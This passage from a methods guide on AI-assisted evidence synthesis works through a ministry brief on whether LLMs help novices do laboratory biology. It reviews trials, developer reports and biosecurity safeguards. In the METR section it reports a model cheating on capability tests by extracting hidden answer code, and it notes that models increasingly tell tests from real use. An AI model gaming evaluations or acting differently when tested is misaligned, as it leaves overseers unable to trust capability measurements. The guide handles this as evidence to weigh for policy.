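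The repeat extractions in the protocol, on 25 trials, will measure how much the answers agree over time, but not whether the changed answers are better or worse. A review team can run a similar check on a smaller scale by rerunning 100 old records each week. If the answers differ more than they normally do between two runs on the same day, the team repeats the full test.

When a model is updated, comparing it with the old version takes less time than testing it from scratch. Suppose the old and new models both screen 1,000 records and disagree on 30. One person can read those 30 in half an hour and see which model was right more often. This won't reveal relevant studies that both models reject, so the team still needs new labelled records from time to time.

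In a living review, the relevant studies for the test can come from the regular searches. If a monthly search returns 300 new records and people label them all before the AI screens them, each labeller spends five hours a month. At 2% relevance, the team will have 60 new relevant studies after ten months, just over the 59 needed for the 95% test. Many of the records will also be newer than the model's training data. But the model may change during those ten months, and the team would then have to run the current version on all 60.

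### When to update a living review

A fixed update schedule is simple, but it can produce updates that change nothing and miss a major study published the day after an update. It is better to search on a schedule and decide in advance which findings will trigger a new version.

For an agency that acts only on effects above 5 points, the team can calculate what a new study would have to find to reverse the decision. The two invented studies in the first section gave a combined effect of 5.2 points, with a total weight of 1.25. A new study with a standard error of 1 would have a weight of 1. If it found an effect of *x*, the combined effect would become (1.25 × 5.2 + *x*) / 2.25, which is below 5 whenever *x* is below 4.75. The agency would therefore need an immediate update if the study found 4 points, but could wait for the next scheduled update if it found 6. A smaller study with a standard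 error of 3 would reverse the decision only if it found less than about 2.75 points.

Other events can make a review out of date without any new estimate.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A journal retracts or corrects an included study | Recalculate without it, or with the corrected figures, the same day |
| A developer replaces an AI model that the evidence is about | Mark the affected findings and lower their certainty until someone tests the new model |
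| The law or the proposed policy changes | Check whether the review still answers the right question |
| The AI tool fails a retest | Have people recheck recent decisions that could change the result |
| The agency must renew or drop a provisional rule | Finish an update before the date on which members settle their positions |

Someone has to be responsible for watching for these events, with a deputy to cover holidays. The front page of the review should show the date of the last search and whether any trigger has occurred since, so that an official who opens it between updates can tell whether it is still current. When the agency has made a final decision and no longer needs the answer, the team should label the review as closed so that nobody thinks it is still being updated.

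## A worked case: three weeks to advise on an AI governance decision

Suppose a ministry has to decide whether to require AI developers to build safeguards against biological misuse into their models. On Monday 2 November 2026, it gives a team of three people three weeks to find out whether access to current LLMs helps novices do laboratory biology. The ministry, the team and the working hours are invented, but the evidence is real.

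### Turning the request into a question

The minister will decide on Friday 20 November, but the team learns by asking that officials will settle their recommendation on Thursday morning. The brief therefore has to arrive by Wednesday 18 November, the 13th working day. Because that date is fixed, the rule for weighing delay against error favours a fast synthesis.

The population is people with little or no laboratory experience, the intervention is access to LLMs, and the comparator is the internet alone, since a novice without an LLM can still read articles and watch videos. The outcome is harder to define because "help" could mean finishing a whole procedure, finishing one step or answering questions on a screen. The team writes in the protocol that physical laboratory work counts most, and that "current" means the models developers offer in November 2026.

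The ministry also needs to know whether mandatory safeguards would reduce any help that LLMs give. It didn't ask this, so the team adds it as a second question.

### The plan

The three people have 200 hours between them.

| Working day | Work | AI's part | Human hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree the question, the date and what each answer would change | None | 10 | 5% |
| 2 | Write the protocol, fix the model version, ask experts to name studies | Suggests search terms | 14 | 7% |
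| 3 | Search databases, save system cards and evaluators' reports | Looks for papers the keyword search missed | 16 | 8% |
| 4–5 | Screen the records | Screens every record as a second reader | 34 | 17% |
| 6–7 | Extract the data | Fills in the form, except for the decisive numbers | 28 | 14% |
| 8–9 | Appraise the studies | Lists possible flaws | 34 | 17% |
| 10 | Repeat the search, combine the results, grade the certainty | None | 16 | 8% |
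| 11 | Write the brief from the extraction table | Drafts the background | 14 | 7% |
| 12 | Compare each claim with its source, get comments from an outside expert and an official | Argues against the draft | 16 | 8% |
| 13 | Revise, search once more, deliver | None | 10 | 5% |
| 14–15 | Answer questions and correct any errors | None | 8 | 4% |

Suppose the search returns 1,200 records, of which 15 are relevant. Fifteen is too few to validate an AI screener. Even if it kept all of them, the team could be 95% confident only that it catches at least 82% of relevant records. So one person reads every abstract, which takes 20 hours at one a minute, and the AI separately screens them all. Settling 90 disagreements takes another 3 hours, and reading 44 full texts takes 11. Some models' safety filters may block papers on biology, and the team counts blocked records as kept.

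AI saves the 20 hours that a second human screener would have needed. If it also saves 41 minutes per study in extraction, as in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, that adds about 10 hours for 15 studies. The work then takes about 200 hours instead of 230. AI makes it only 1.15 times as fast because the field is small and most of the hours go on judging a few awkward studies.

Two relevant publications came out on Friday 6 November, two days after the first search. The repeat search on day 10 finds them while the team still has time to appraise them. On day 12 a person looks up every reference, the step that South Africa's drafters missed.

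### What the main trial found

The largest study of this question is a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks working without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless materials. One group of 77 could use the internet and LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The LLMs had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

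| Measure | With LLMs | Internet alone | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Finished the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Statistical estimate for the core sequence | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| Statistical estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The estimates in the last two rows point in the opposite direction from the estimate in the first row because they draw on all five tasks, and the LLM group did better on four of them. An extraction error could easily slip through here. The intervals in the first and last rows both happen to end at 2.62, so someone who checked that number by searching the paper could find it beside the wrong estimate.

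The trial was well designed in most respects. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, an independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who scored the work didn't know which group it came from. However, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the sessions ended, though before they knew who was in which group. Because so few people had finished, they also devised the pooled estimates afterwards, and these deserve less trust than the planned comparison.

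The paper's discussion states that LLMs improved performance on cell culture. But the result was statistically significant only among people who had attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). Among all participants, the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The team should report the result for all participants, because dropping those who left early can make the groups less comparable.

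Two published counts of partial progress also differ. Hong and colleagues report that a larger share of the LLM group completed the step in 21 of 22 monitored steps, while Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives 16 of 17. The two sources may divide the work into steps differently. The brief doesn't need either number, so the team leaves both out and asks the researchers about the difference later.

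The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design. The authors declared no competing interests. The Forum's involvement is a reason to report the funding, but not to discount a trial with a registered plan and public code.

### Three summaries and the advice they lead to

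An official who sees one sentence about this trial could reach very different conclusions depending on the sentence.

| Sentence in the brief | Likely conclusion | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "The trial found no significant difference." | LLMs don't help, so safeguards are unnecessary | The trial could easily have missed a large effect |
| "LLMs may make success 1.4 times as likely." | LLMs help, so safeguards are necessary | The interval includes no help at all |
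| "The trial tested outdated models." | The trial can be ignored | Part of its evidence doesn't depend on the model |

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core sequence, but only 6.6% did. So few people finished that two more in the LLM group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's. Hong and colleagues calculate that if LLMs had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial found no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that LLMs don't help.

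The figure of 1.42 is for a typical single task, and the estimate for the whole sequence is 1.32. If 6.6% of novices finish with the internet alone, about 8.7% would finish with an LLM, with an interval of 4.6% to 15.5%. The ministry may find these percentages more useful than a ratio, because a ratio of 1.32 could describe a rise from 1% to 1.3% or from 50% to 66%.

The models in the trial are more than a year old, but the success rate of novices without AI doesn't depend on them, so it is still a useful baseline for later trials. Experts had disagreed widely about this baseline, one of the trial's authors notes in a February post published by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models (METR, 2026).

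### Evidence on newer models

The evidence since the trial suggests that newer models could help more, but doesn't show how much more. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed participants' conversations with the LLMs and found that the models often gave wrong advice. This may have contributed to the novices' failures, which many people had attributed mainly to a lack of practical skills that no text can teach. If so, better models could help, and the analysis indicates that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. However, it compares only advice, and a novice with good advice may still fail at the bench.

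LLMs help novices much more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study had 57 participants, some with experience testing language models, and like the trial, it used 2025 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, compares this result with the trial's and suggests that LLMs may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. The team shouldn't average the two results, because the studies measured different outcomes.

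Novices may also get better at using the same models. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in Hindustan Times, reports that novices with LLMs scored 28% on one test of laboratory troubleshooting, while recent LLMs scored between 55% and 61% on their own. In the trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture to the model. But people who used the LLMs more did no better at cell culture, so practice alone may not close the gap.

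Tests of AI agents working without people are newer but less relevant, because they don't measure how well a model helps a novice. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Choosing the next experiment is a trained scientist's job, so a model that scores low might still be able to guide a novice through a known procedure. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, the other publication of 6 November, also tests agents, using 100 new tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data.

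### Developers' own tests

Developers often have the only results for the newest models. Given their interest in the findings, a person should read these documents in full and answer some basic questions about each test:

- Which version did the developer test, and were its safeguards on?
- Who took part, and what could the comparison group use?
- What result would have counted as dangerous, and did the developer decide this beforehand?
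- Who marked the answers?
- Which planned tests are missing from the published results?

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, reports a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. They scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, and the assessors judged none of the plans fully viable. The difference is large, and the result belongs in the brief as a sign that newer models can help trained people plan. It doesn't answer the question about novices in a laboratory, because the participants were experts and the work was on paper.

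The team also has to read the wording of such documents carefully. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. That leaves open whether the models would help, so the extraction form needs a third option, "not excluded", in addition to "yes" and "no".

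A developer's test may also understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. A low score is reassuring only if the testers checked whether the model could tell it was being tested and gave it the tools a real user would have.

None of the studies measured how much mandatory safeguards would reduce the help that models give. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards. This raises concern about the safeguards of 2025, but it relies on self-reports, and developers may have strengthened the filters since.

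### The paragraph for the ministry

A randomised trial starts at "high" certainty. For the effect of mid-2025 models on novices, the team lowers this by two levels to "low", because the estimate is so imprecise. For current models it lowers the grade again, to "very low", because nobody tested them. It then writes:

Nobody yet knows whether the AI models available today help people with little training to do laboratory biology. The best evidence is a trial of 153 novices in summer 2025. Of those who could use AI as well as the internet, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had the internet alone. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Further analysis suggests that AI may have made success at a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could be from 0.7 to 2.6. Newer models appear to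 give better laboratory advice, but a search up to 18 November found no trial of them with novices in a laboratory, and no study of how far mandatory safeguards would reduce any risk. The evidence does not show that current AI is harmless when novices use it, or that it enables them to make dangerous organisms. If the ministry considers a missed danger much worse than a needless restriction, it could require safeguards for a limited period, pay for a new trial and decide whether to renew the safeguards when the results arrive.

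The recommendation in the last sentence depends on a preference only the ministry can supply. A ministry more worried about obstructing research could read the same paragraph and decide to pay for the trial first.

### Another number that needs its conditions

The ministry may also ask how capable the newest models are in general. One common measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, so the estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts.

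| Score for a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If a law applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under one scoring method and covered under the other two.

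Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success equates finding the answer with doing the work. Leaving out those attempts removes all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged, partly from other test scores OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far more capable than its competitors.

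If an extraction form has a single box for "time horizon", the AI will fill it with one of these numbers, and the excerpt beside it will be accurate. The form therefore needs boxes for the scoring rule, the interval and the testers' verdict. A suitable sentence for the brief is: "METR could not reliably measure this model's time horizon, and its estimates ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how it scored cheating."

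The brief should also mention the limits on METR's independence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information, and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

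### Slower syntheses by experts

The ministry could instead rely on a large international assessment such as the *International AI Safety Report*, which began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the UK. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a team of more than 30 writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. Then a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations reviews a full draft, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Report makes no policy recommendations. Its account of this process doesn't describe how the writers searched for studies or mention any use of AI.

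The first edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that a yearly report could not keep up, so they introduced shorter Key Updates. Two came out between the editions, on 15 October and 25 November 2025 (AAP, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

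The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025. The trial by Hong and colleagues came out on 18 February 2026, so a ministry that relied only on the Report in November would miss the most relevant study on its question.

The United Nations has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Fudan University, the General Assembly set it up in August 2025 to synthesise scattered research into a shared base of facts. The United Nations says the panel's 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) came out in July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, says the next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027, which is about six months too late for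 the invented ministry.

These assessments have strengths that a three-week brief can't match. Dozens of specialists have argued over the wording, and governments that nominated some of them may be more willing to accept the result. The team should therefore use the Report for definitions and background, and put most of its effort into evidence from December 2025 onwards. It still needs to search for older studies, because nothing in the Report's account of its process suggests a systematic search. It also shouldn't treat agreement between the two bodies as fully independent confirmation, since Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

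### The evidence dilemma

AI models change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

Some people want governments to act on the evidence they have. When the UN panel's report came out, the Secretary-General told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). He argued that the longer AI advanced without shared rules, the less say they would have in the outcome. The METR post on the biology trial gives a more practical reason to act early. Recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a developer that started building them only after a trial had found a danger would be months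 late. Using filters early also gives developers time to correct those that refuse legitimate scientific questions.

The trial gives a reason for caution about acting on forecasts. Before the results came out, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would finish the core sequence. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. A government that had relied on the forecasts would have overestimated how many novices succeed, with or without AI. The forecasters may still have been right about the ratio between the groups, because their predictions imply a ratio of 2.25, which is within the trial's interval (upper limit 2.62).

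Those who want to wait can also point out that a rule might require the wrong thing. If most people can get around a filter, requiring it would burden researchers and do little to stop anyone else. A government may find such a rule hard to replace once companies have built their systems around it.

The METR post distinguishes between when developers should start building safeguards and when they must use them reliably. The ministry could resolve part of this dispute by deciding the two separately. It could require developers to have tested safeguards ready now, and to switch them on if a trial shows an effect above a stated size. This works only for models that stay under the developer's control, so if a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the ministry has to decide before the release.

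### What faster synthesis cannot fix

AI can shorten the time between a study's publication and its appearance in a brief. An automatic search could have flagged Hong and colleagues' paper on the day it came out, and a team with a form ready could have appraised it that week. For this question, though, most of the delay came before publication. The paper appeared 180 days after the last laboratory session, and four people had worked on the trial for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

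A search cannot find trials that have not been run, and testing current models properly would take a larger trial than Active Site's. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, more than three times as many as Active Site recruited. The METR post puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million and proposes running new ones about twice a year, but describes finding skilled staff as a greater obstacle than money. Answering most of the ministry's questions about safeguards and trained users would take further studies, which would be harder to design.

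AI also can't find results that developers haven't published. The team can ask for them, and the ministry may have legal powers to demand them. The brief should list what the team requested and who refused, so that the minister doesn't assume the missing results are good.

Disagreement about values would remain even with perfect evidence. An earlier example assigned a loss of 50 to a needless restriction and 350 to a dangerous permission. If the safeguards work, an official who accepts those losses would require them whenever the chance that current models are dangerous is above 50 / (50 + 350) = 12.5%. An official who considers the two mistakes equally bad would require them only if the chance were above 50%. If both officials put the chance at 30%, they agree on the evidence but give the minister opposite advice. The team can show the minister both thresholds, but it shouldn't choose between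 them.
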